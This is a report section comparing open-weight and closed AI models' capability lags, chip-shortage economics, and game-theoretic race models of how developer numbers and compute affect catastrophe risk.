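### How far behind the open-weight models are

Raschka's lags of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro and six for Amazon's Ergo come from a general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested cybersecurity a few months earlier in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, combined 17 tests. Epoch AI calculates averages from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

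| Source | Models and test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, December 2026 | 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, same index and date | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average for January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models, private tests | 8–10 |
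| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 |

Most of these measures count the time since a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score, so the result depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because the lag grows each day until a better open model appears. An average over months or years avoids this but hides recent changes. Barry's figure dates from a week before Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro, so it describes an older model than Raschka's does.

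The gap also depends on which skill is tested. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short cybersecurity tasks, but on simulated attacks with many steps it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI is less confident in the second result because it rests on fewer tests. Closed models also made a large jump in cybersecurity in April 2026 that open models had not yet matched. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

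Private tests show a longer lag than public ones, probably because developers train on public questions or very similar ones. According to the LessWrong analysis, the lag on real work is likely to be longer still. Consistent with this, when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks that the best closed models handled well (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But some private tests may exaggerate the lag, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse.

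Every measure in the table uses public models, so the table probably understates how far Chinese developers are behind American ones. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. Chinese developers can keep improving their models during those months.

Analysts also disagree about the trend. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. The LessWrong analysis found that the general lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* offers an explanation for such conflicts: the gap moves in cycles, with open models catching up to one generation of closed models before the next generation pulls away. A trend measured over a year or two may mostly reflect where in the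 cycle it starts.

Compute alone does not explain the lag. Amazon owns far more chips than Moonshot, yet its best open-weight model is about twice as far behind. Companies with the most compute usually keep their best models closed or, like Amazon, have invested less in frontier models than the leaders. The lag of American open-weight models is therefore weak evidence about chip shortages.

### How much ground the followers have made up

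A rough calculation connects the lag to the shortage of chips. The five largest American developers' combined compute grew about 4.2-fold in 2025. If the compute needed to reach a given standard halves every eight months, better methods add a factor of about 2.8 a year. Together these make the leaders' effective compute grow about 12-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods would then trail by:

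12 months × log 10 ÷ log 12 ≈ 11 months

A lag of four months would mean this developer had made up a factor of about 4.4 in compute through efficiency and copying. A lag of seven months would mean a factor of 2.3, and the lag of eight to ten months on private tests would mean only 1.3 to 1.9. These numbers fit Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows the gap without closing it. The calculation uses total compute in place of training compute, so it gives at best the rough size of the effect.

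It also suggests that a worldwide compute shortage would lengthen the lag even if followers became no weaker relative to the leader. If everyone's compute stopped growing and only better methods moved the frontier, a tenfold compute disadvantage would amount to a lag of 8 × log₂ 10, or about 27 months. The lag would be longer because the leader would have taken more time to make the same progress. Anyone who tracks only the lag in months could mistake this for a collapse of open-weight AI.

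### Why developers give models away, and who can run them

Moonshot was short of chips for Kimi K3. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that releasing the weights lets a developer in this position spread its model using computing capacity that other companies have built. Moonshot can still sell its own subscriptions and access to the model. Chan thinks the chip controls make this strategy more attractive but don't fully explain it.

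Developers have other reasons to release open models. Wide use attracts programmers who improve and adapt a model, and by March 2026 they had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A free model can also undercut rivals and make a little-known company famous. Baidu cited DeepSeek's success when it abandoned its commitment to closed models. But Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, has wavered about releasing its best ones, and Alibaba showed signs in early 2026 of keeping more of its models closed.

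Scarcity probably strengthens the motive to release open weights for a developer whose own chips are fully booked. It loses few sales to outside hosts because it couldn't have served those customers itself. The motive weakens once the developer has spare chips, because it might then have served the customers who go elsewhere. Revenue matters in the long run because a developer needs money to buy chips for its next model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability.

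A worldwide shortage would hurt the ability to run open models more than the motive for releasing them. Chinese developers could rely on outside hosts because those hosts had chips, but in the 2026 shortage, startups that host open models were already struggling to get enough. The models have also become much larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so a host needs at least 18 H100s to hold one copy. A university or small company may be free to download such a model but lack the chips to run it.

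However, hosts might still keep open models. They care about how much money each chip earns, and a sparse model can answer many more requests per chip than a model that uses all its parameters. According to Axios, customers don't need the best model for most corporate work. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. High chip rents could push customers toward the cheaper models and make it worthwhile to keep hosting them.

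### State support and leaky controls

Chinese developers had government help that a small laboratory elsewhere might not get in a shortage. The provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half, according to Luong, and the government also subsidises customers who use AI models. Cheaper electricity saves little for a company with modern chips. An H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while renting one cost about $20,600 a year at March 2026 prices, so halving the power bill would save the equivalent of about 2.5% of the rent. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so the subsidy is worth more to companies that run them.

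State backing can also reduce the compute available to developers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. This guarantees Chinese chipmakers some customers, which may be useful later, but for now it sometimes leaves developers with weaker machines than they could have bought.

Government support did not bring Chinese spending close to the American level. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures that Luong cites, while China's major cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. Bank of America estimated China's total at up to $98 billion. The American companies spent about 3.6 to 9 times as much, which may be partly because Chinese companies could not buy the chips they wanted.

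The controls also had gaps, so Chinese developers never faced the full shortage that the rules were meant to create. They had older stocks of chips, chips that Nvidia designed to stay just within the limits, rented capacity abroad and smuggled hardware. The survival of six of the eight developers is therefore evidence about the effects of a partial shortage. The remote-access rule may provide a harder test if BIS enforces it and refuses most licences.

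The controls also did not reduce the world's supply of chips. Nvidia could sell elsewhere the chips it couldn't sell to China, and according to Parekh, the November rule will probably also redirect chips rather than remove them. While Chinese developers were short of chips, American developers kept training better models, publishing some of their ideas and selling model outputs that others could learn from. In a worldwide shortage, the leading developers would have fewer chips for this work, and small developers in every country would have to look for substitutes at the same time.

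## Race models: what changes when the number of developers falls

A shortage that removed some frontier developers could also change how carefully the others behave. The field has not yet shrunk to two or three developers, so researchers study the question with race models, which are mathematical models of developers who gain by finishing first and can trade safety for speed. Most of these models imply that having fewer developers is safer, but some imply the opposite. The results differ mainly because of different assumptions about what developers know and who bears the danger each developer adds.

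### Two teams or five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

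A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which makes a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the two are equally bad.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/µ. The cut costs it ε/n, because its lower safety matters only if it wins. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

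s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one that causes the disaster. Each team then risks less by cutting corners, for the same gain.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

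| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row. But lowering enmity can reduce the risk almost as much as having fewer teams. When five teams know everything, halving their enmity reduces the risk from 67% to 45%, while removing three of them reduces it to 42%.

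Bova and colleagues suggest that developers could lower enmity by all promising part of any enormous profits to good causes, because losing would then matter less. If developers value donated money 60% as much as money they keep, a pledge of 60% of the profits reduces an enmity of 1 to about 0.53.

More teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8, where the risk is about 5% for both. At µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This exception therefore applies to races that are already fairly safe.

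### Why more information can add danger

Teams in this model are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. If they know every team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1, where ∆ is its lead over the runner-up.

For example, suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.6. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3. Winning would then be worth about 0.3 to it. Losing is worth (1 − 0.5) × 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to try. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would gain by overtaking. With a lead of only 0.05, the runner-up would gain by overtaking whenever the leader's safety was above 0.1.

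This also explains why adding teams increases the danger when everyone's capability is public. The average lead with n teams is µ/(n + 1), so it is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five.

The model may overstate the danger of information because the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. In this version, states that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Overall, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

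Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. That may describe frontier models fairly well, since developers often improve them by using more compute and refining known methods. If so, three evenly matched developers who watched each other closely could be in more danger than three who did not. But in both of these race models, each side sets its safety level only once, so no developer can use what it learns about the others to catch cheating and respond.

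### Why a few firms can cooperate more easily

The textbook argument that fewer firms cooperate more easily comes from the theory of repeated games, in which the same firms interact many times. Suppose N firms have agreed to go slowly and share a prize worth 1 in each period. A firm that cheats takes the whole prize once, then gets nothing because cooperation collapses. Each firm values next period's money at δ times today's, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

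A firm that keeps cooperating gets 1/N now, δ/N next period, δ²/N after that, and so on. The total is 1/N divided by (1 − δ). Cheating is worth 1. Cooperation therefore holds if:

(1/N) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

The discount factor has to be at least 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. A firm in a small group has more to lose because its share of the prize is larger.

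The discount factor also includes the chance that there will be a next period. A firm that discounts the future by 10% a year, and sees a one-in-three chance each year that somebody ends the race, has a discount factor of about 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.6. That would be high enough for two firms to cooperate but not for three. Slow detection lengthens each period, which lowers the discount factor further.

This argument assumes that the firms share the prize equally. A firm with a share q needs a discount factor of at least 1 − q to keep to the agreement, so the smallest firm is the most tempted to cheat. If two firms split the prize 90 to 10, the smaller one needs 0.9, compared with 0.8 for each of five equal firms. So a shortage that left one large firm and one small one could make an agreement harder to keep, even with fewer firms.

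The assumption that cheating brings only a one-time gain may also be wrong for AI. If a firm could win the whole prize permanently by cheating, no discount factor below 1 would keep even two firms cooperating. They would need another reason for restraint, such as fear of the disaster itself. The same condition applies to price cartels, so anything that helps a few developers agree on safety may also help them agree on prices.

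### When two firms can pace themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examine whether fear of disaster is enough to make AI developers slow down. The question arose from the September 2026 debate over "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. In their model, two firms continuously choose a speed between 0 and 1, and each can respond to the other's choices. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

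A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both firms pace themselves, moving at speed g along the threshold, they run no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β). If both race at full speed, profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth, and both do better by pacing if the risk of disaster is higher than that. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the risk, which changes over time, as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing equally unattractive.

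| Effective hazard | What happens when strategies depend only on the current positions |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms can race but can't sustain pacing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing can last |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing can last, and racing whatever happens can't |

In the middle range both firms would usually prefer to pace, but each may race because it expects the other to. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this range covers hazards from 0.5 to 1. If safety research speeds up so that g = 0.75, the range falls to between 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard that stayed at 0.6 would fall within the range before the change and above it afterwards. Progress on safety can therefore make it easier for two rivals to pace, as well as making their models safer.

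As rivalry becomes fiercer (β approaches α), the firms gain less by advancing together, so pacing becomes worthwhile at a lower hazard. But β does not affect the upper limit, so the range of hazards in which they can get stuck racing becomes wider.

The two firms can enforce pacing by keeping to speed g and threatening to race forever if either departs from it. This works only if each can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that cheats can race throughout the lag and keep the lead it builds up. At low hazards the firms can't sustain pacing however short the lag, and at high hazards they can sustain it even with a long one. At intermediate hazards they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough.

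With the values above, raising a constant hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest lag that still permits pacing about seven times as long. This matters because OpenAI and Anthropic often take months to release a finished model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator stationed inside each laboratory could shorten the effective lag.

This conclusion doesn't really contradict Armstrong and colleagues. Information is dangerous in their model because teams learn that a rival is close but cannot agree or retaliate, while here it helps because firms can respond. A shortage that left two developers would make monitoring simpler. But this model covers only two firms, so it cannot show how much harder pacing would be with three or four. Its firms also care about disaster only as a loss of profit, and would race if they underestimated the danger.

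### How many labs, and how hard they race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, directly calculates how the number of labs affects the race. The calculation covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its compute for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and making models more capable. A lab that puts less compute into capability finishes later, but by then it knows more about how to make its models safe.

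Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk from each month. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. The hurdle is the reduction in the industry's cumulative hazard that a lab demands before it accepts one more month of delay. The higher the hurdle, the harder the lab races:

hurdle = Nr + k(N − 1) × P ÷ (P + NB)

- N is the number of labs.
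- r is the monthly discount rate, or the cost of waiting a month for the same money.
- k is the contest sensitivity, or how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning.
- P is the commercial prize that only the winner gets.
- B is the value that every lab has if there is no catastrophe, whether it wins or not.

The formula comes from comparing what one lab gains and loses by finishing a month earlier. The lab saves r by not waiting, and its better chance of winning the prize adds k × (N − 1)/N × P/(P + NB) to the proportional gain. Finishing earlier also adds to the danger, but the lab's own research accounts for only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so multiplying the gains by N gives the hurdle for the industry as a whole.

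With r = 0.25%, k = 7.5% and P = 3B, the hurdle for three labs is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Nearly all of it comes from the contest. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because no lab would gain a lead and the labs would together take the whole hazard into account.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
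|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The probabilities of 53%, 75% and 81% come from a chosen scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% for full-speed development from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set k so that three labs would choose to race at that speed. The figures for two and four labs follow from those choices. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead, three racing labs would have a hurdle of only 1.7%, and a common rule would reduce the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

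The relative sizes are more informative. Going from three labs to two removes about a third of the extra risk that racing creates. Most of the rest disappears only when the two stop competing, by merging or accepting a common rule. With one lab, the formula reduces to r, the same hurdle as under the common rule.

Other changes reduce the risk about as much as removing a lab does. Halving k, which makes a head start matter less, reduces the risk with three labs to 49%. Requiring each lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety reduces it to 54%, even though the labs respond by racing faster. If only one of the three labs slows to the common-rule pace, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is 57%. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model, because it leaves labs free to choose their speed.

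### Why some models make two the worst number

A different assumption about danger reverses the result. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who choose how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe. Whether that happens depends only on the least restrained developer. A single developer would be fairly careful, two are the worst case, and further competitors make everyone more careful.

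In the model, catastrophe is more likely with fewer developers because a small increase in strength is more likely to beat one rival than four, while a catastrophe is just as bad for a developer however many others share it. The result holds as long as developers value winning no more than avoiding catastrophe. If they value winning a tenth as much, and strength has a moderate effect on who wins, the probability of catastrophe is 6.7% with two developers, 6.1% with three and just under 5% with five.

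Extra competitors help less when strength matters more. With ten times the sensitivity to strength, Polborn's formula gives 42% for two developers and 32% for five. But the formula ensures only that no developer gains from a small departure from the agreed level of restraint, and one of the five would gain by loosening its restrictions by 5%. Ruling out larger departures as well raises the figure for five to about 38%. These are also the safest outcomes the model allows, and another equilibrium in which everyone is completely reckless is always possible.

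Gan's hurdle rises with the number of labs partly because each lab's share of the total hazard shrinks as others join. When Gan instead keeps the hazard from each lab fixed, the hurdle is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so adding labs beyond the third makes each one race slightly less hard. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because each new lab is a possible source of catastrophe.

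The disagreement is largely about whether another equally careful developer adds danger. It adds none if all developers face the same unknown threshold, as in Polborn's model, but it does if each laboratory runs a separate risk of making its own mistake. Real AI development probably has both shared and separate dangers. An unexpected ability might appear in everyone's models at about the same level of training, but a security failure or a badly designed experiment happens at one laboratory.

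Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), also supports having fewer firms. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed total, they put more of it into speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving their goal to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that they do this because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether it took part or not, so it might as well try to win.

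The fixed total makes this model closer to a compute shortage than Gan's model, in which each lab's compute stays the same however many other labs there are. When a real developer drops out, its rivals can take over its chips. In Gan's equations, two surviving labs that each gained 50% more compute would keep the same pace and give research a smaller share of their compute, unless they were already at the upper limit. This is because extra chips don't change the hurdle and safety learning doesn't depend on total compute. Gan's model is therefore a weak basis for predicting what survivors would do with a departed rival's chips.

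### What open developers contribute

Gan also considers an industry in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead because all of them work from the same frontier, so the contest part of the hurdle disappears. Each lab's research also moves every lab forward and adds to a shared hazard. Its effects on speed and danger are diluted equally, so the lab weighs them as the whole industry would. The hurdle falls to r, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule, however many labs there are.

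This is surprising, because people usually expect openness to speed up AI. Sharing does let a lab make more progress for a given effort, but in the model it also removes most of the reason to make the effort. Gan notes that real publication falls short of the sharing in the model in three ways: delays give the publishing lab a temporary lead, labs can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use whatever they read. Publishing an AI model's weights also shares much less than publishing findings, since the weights don't reveal how the developer trained the model or what it learned from failed experiments.

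No cooperative system like the one Gan describes exists, so a shortage of computing power that removed the open developers would not destroy one. The leading laboratories keep their best methods private, and open developers are too far behind for their publications to stop the leaders from racing each other.

Open developers may still restrain the race by making victory less valuable. A leader can't charge high prices for long if customers can soon download something similar. This lowers P, the prize in Gan's formula. Suppose three closed labs compete for a prize of P = B because open models hold profits down. Their hurdle is 4.5%, and the scenario's probability of catastrophe is 49%. If the open developers disappear and the prize triples to 3B, the hurdle returns to 8.3% and the probability to 75%. Even if the shortage also removed one of the closed labs, the probability would be 53%, slightly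 higher than the 49% before the field shrank.

That example assumes that open models have a large effect on the prize, but nobody has measured that effect. It also assumes that the open developers are too far behind to add danger themselves. If they were close enough to compete for the lead, removing them would reduce N as well as raise P, and these changes would have opposing effects. A smaller field is least likely to slow the race if the developers that disappear are the ones that limit what the winner can earn.

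## Race models: what changes when compute is scarcer or less equally shared

Besides changing the number of frontier developers, a shortage of compute would leave those that remained with fewer chips than they had planned for, and some would lose much more of their supply than others. Either change could affect how a developer divides its chips between making a model stronger and making it safe.

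### When dearer compute makes developers safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a race in which developers buy compute and split it between performance and safety. A developer that spends Xₚ units of compute on performance and Xₛ units on safety gets:

p = B × Xₚᵇ

s = A × Xₛᵃ ÷ pᵗ

- p is performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance.
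- s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of safety.
- B and A measure how productive compute is at creating performance and safety.
- b and a measure how fast performance and safety grow with compute. If b is 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance.
- t measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If t is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety.

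Winning is worth 1. A disaster cancels the prize and subtracts d from every developer's payoff. In the main version of the model, each developer adds its own risk, so every developer has to be safe to avoid a disaster.

If compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less of it for both safety and performance. Spending less on safety makes a disaster more likely, but spending less on performance leaves a weaker model that is easier to make safe. For two identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if t is greater than a/b. They checked this numerically for many sets of values but did not formally prove it.

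The condition comes from what happens when a developer changes both kinds of spending by the same factor c. Its odds of safety are then multiplied by c^(a − tb). Suppose a and b are both 0.5, which puts the dividing line at t = 1, and the developer halves all its compute:

- With t = 0.5, the odds are multiplied by 0.5^0.25, or about 0.84. Odds of 9 to 1 fall to 7.6 to 1, and the chance of safety falls from 90% to 88%.
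- With t = 1.5, they are multiplied by 0.5^(−0.25), or about 1.19. The same odds rise to 10.7 to 1, and the chance of safety rises to 91%.

This shows the returns to scale, but not the full equilibrium, because developers can also change how they split their remaining compute. Suppose two developers each get a fixed ration of 1 unit, with A = 10, B = 1 and d = 1. If t is 0.5 and the ration is halved, each raises the share it uses for safety from 49% to 53%. The odds of safety fall by 11%, instead of the 16% they would fall if the split didn't change. If t is 1.5, each cuts the safety share from 54% to 50%, and the odds rise by 7% instead of 19%. In both cases, the developers' response makes the effect smaller but doesn't reverse it.

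### Fewer developers with less compute each

Developers in the model can't enter or leave the race, though a shortage might make them do so. Jensen and colleagues suggest adding entry and exit in later work. Without this, the model can't predict whether a shortage would reduce the number of developers, but its equations can be used to compare races with different numbers of developers.

The table uses the same values as the example above and starts with four developers with 1 unit of compute each. It covers both of the paper's assumptions about danger, that every developer can cause a disaster and that only the winner can.

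| Probability of disaster | Anyone can cause it, t = 0.5 | Anyone can cause it, t = 1.5 | Only the winner can, t = 0.5 | Only the winner can, t = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers, 1 unit each | 36% | 24% | 14% | 11% |
| Two developers, 2 units each | 18% | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Two developers, 1 unit each | 20% | 14% | 12% | 9% |
| Two developers, ½ unit each | 22% | 13% | 14% | 8% |
| Two developers, ¼ unit each | 25% | 12% | 15% | 8% |

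If any developer can cause a disaster, the number of developers affects the risk much more than how much compute each has. Going from four developers to two cuts the risk by almost half when each keeps 1 unit of compute. Cutting the two remaining developers' compute from 2 units to a quarter of a unit changes the risk by only a few percentage points.

If only the winner can cause a disaster, going from four developers to two reduces the risk less, and a severe enough shortage can cancel the benefit. With t = 0.5, two developers with a quarter of a unit each are slightly more dangerous than four with a full unit each, because they have too little compute to make even a weaker model as safe.

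The exact percentages depend on the chosen values, especially A and d, but the comparison shows why a forecast about a shortage needs to specify both how many developers drop out and how much compute the others keep. Two remaining developers use as much compute in total as the original four if they have 2 units each, but an eighth as much if they have a quarter of a unit each.

### Who gets the scarce chips

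Developers rarely pay the same price for compute. Jensen and colleagues give OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example of a cloud company favouring one developer. In their model, a large enough price advantage for one developer can bring the probability of a disaster arbitrarily close to zero. Its rivals practically cannot compete, so it is free to spend its cheap compute on safety.

A small advantage can do the opposite. Unless t is fairly low, the favoured developer's extra compute at first raises performance faster than safety, while the rival is still close enough to put pressure on it. A price gap like the one between SpaceX's small and large customers in 2026 hurts small developers but probably doesn't give any leader a decisive advantage over the others, because they all get the lower price.

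Even a developer with no serious rival might take large risks. The result for a large advantage assumes that the prize is fixed and that a stronger model is useful only for winning it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that a firm earns more as its technology improves. In this model, a monopolist stops developing only when the risk of disaster is as high as the growth rate of its profits. If another year of development would raise its profits by 10%, it continues until the risk reaches about 10% a year. Two competing firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would, and may go further. So a shortage that left one developer far ahead could remove competitive pressure without making the leader cautious.

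A lead can also give a developer time to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, published in September 2026, the firm that is behind always races. The leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The model gives both firms the same top speed, but a rival short of chips would presumably take longer to catch up, so the leader could pause for longer.

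Safety also depends on which developer gets cheaper compute. Jensen and colleagues modelled two developers, one of which got twice as much performance from its compute, and let one or both buy compute at half price. When t was high, the safest choice was to favour neither. Favouring the more productive developer was still safer than favouring the weaker one, because helping the weaker one catch up led both to cut corners. At somewhat lower values of t, favouring only the more productive developer was best. When t was low, it could be better to help the weaker developer, which might otherwise cut corners to keep up.

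In this model, giving scarce chips to the most careful developer reliably reduces the danger only if the other developer is wildly overconfident about safety and a disaster can come only from the winner. When the two developers differ less, favouring the careful one can be worse than favouring its rival. Jensen and colleagues explain why with a variant in which one developer fears a disaster more than the other. The less worried developer cuts corners when it falls behind, and the careful one may not be able to make up for that.

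In Polborn's model, where looser restrictions make a technology more competitive, the most reckless developer alone determines how much restraint is possible. The others loosen their own restrictions to match, even if they would prefer to be more careful. Removing a small, careful laboratory would therefore change the most reckless developer's behaviour only by reducing the number of competitors. Removing the most reckless developer could help more. But money, contracts and chip ownership determine which developers remain in a shortage, and none of these favours the careful ones.

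### A fixed pool and a critical number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In one case, the remaining developers take over the chips of a developer that leaves the race. Fewer firms then share the same total computing power, and in the model they put less of it into speed and more into safety.

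Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on how many firms are racing. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and extra resources make it safer. Above that number, firms expect a loss but race anyway, and extra resources make AGI more dangerous. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, explained that a few firms with more resources can spend more on both safety and new capabilities.

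This implies that a shortage would slow the race in either case, but would make AGI riskier if few firms were competing and safer if many were.

A much simpler race than theirs shows how such a switch can arise. Suppose each firm has resources R and spends a fraction D of them on speed. Its chance of finishing first grows with R × D, and if it wins, its AI causes a disaster with probability D. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster costs every firm 1, and firms discount the future by 10% a year. With R = 1, a single firm that spent everything on speed would take a year on average. Each firm then chooses a level of risk that depends on the number of firms and their resources:

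| Number of firms | Risk with R = 1 | Risk with R = 0.5 | Risk with R = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.4% | 22.1% | 23.9% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 28.2% | 28.0% | 26.7% |

The critical number here is three. When somebody reaches AGI, a firm's average payoff is:

(1 − D) ÷ n − D

The payoff is a firm's chance of a safe win among n firms minus D, the chance of a disaster. If D is 25%, the payoff is zero with three firms, positive with two and negative with five. With two firms, a firm therefore loses less by letting the race run on, and extra resources give it more reason to be careful because they bring the gain closer. With five firms, extra resources bring a loss closer, which makes a quick attempt to win more attractive.

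In this example, the number of firms again matters more than their resources. Going from five firms with R = 1 to two with R = 0.5 lowers the risk from 28% to 22%, and almost all of that reduction comes from having three fewer firms. The shortage also raises the average wait for AGI from about eight months to four and a half years, because there are fewer firms and each has fewer resources.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which uses methods for valuing investments under uncertainty, also finds that firms may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. It calls this the "suicide region". Limiting each firm's compute could reduce the risk there, but could increase it when there are fewer firms than the critical number. Bueno de Mesquita's co-author Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain more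 support. A compute shortage might limit the number of competitors but make it harder to support the rest.

### Whether safety needs chips or time

These models assume that safety work needs resources that could otherwise be used to develop AI faster. In Gan's model of several racing labs, safety learning depends partly on the share of compute a lab gives it, but not on the total amount. Half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute. In this model, a shortage therefore gives safety researchers more time without taking away what they need.

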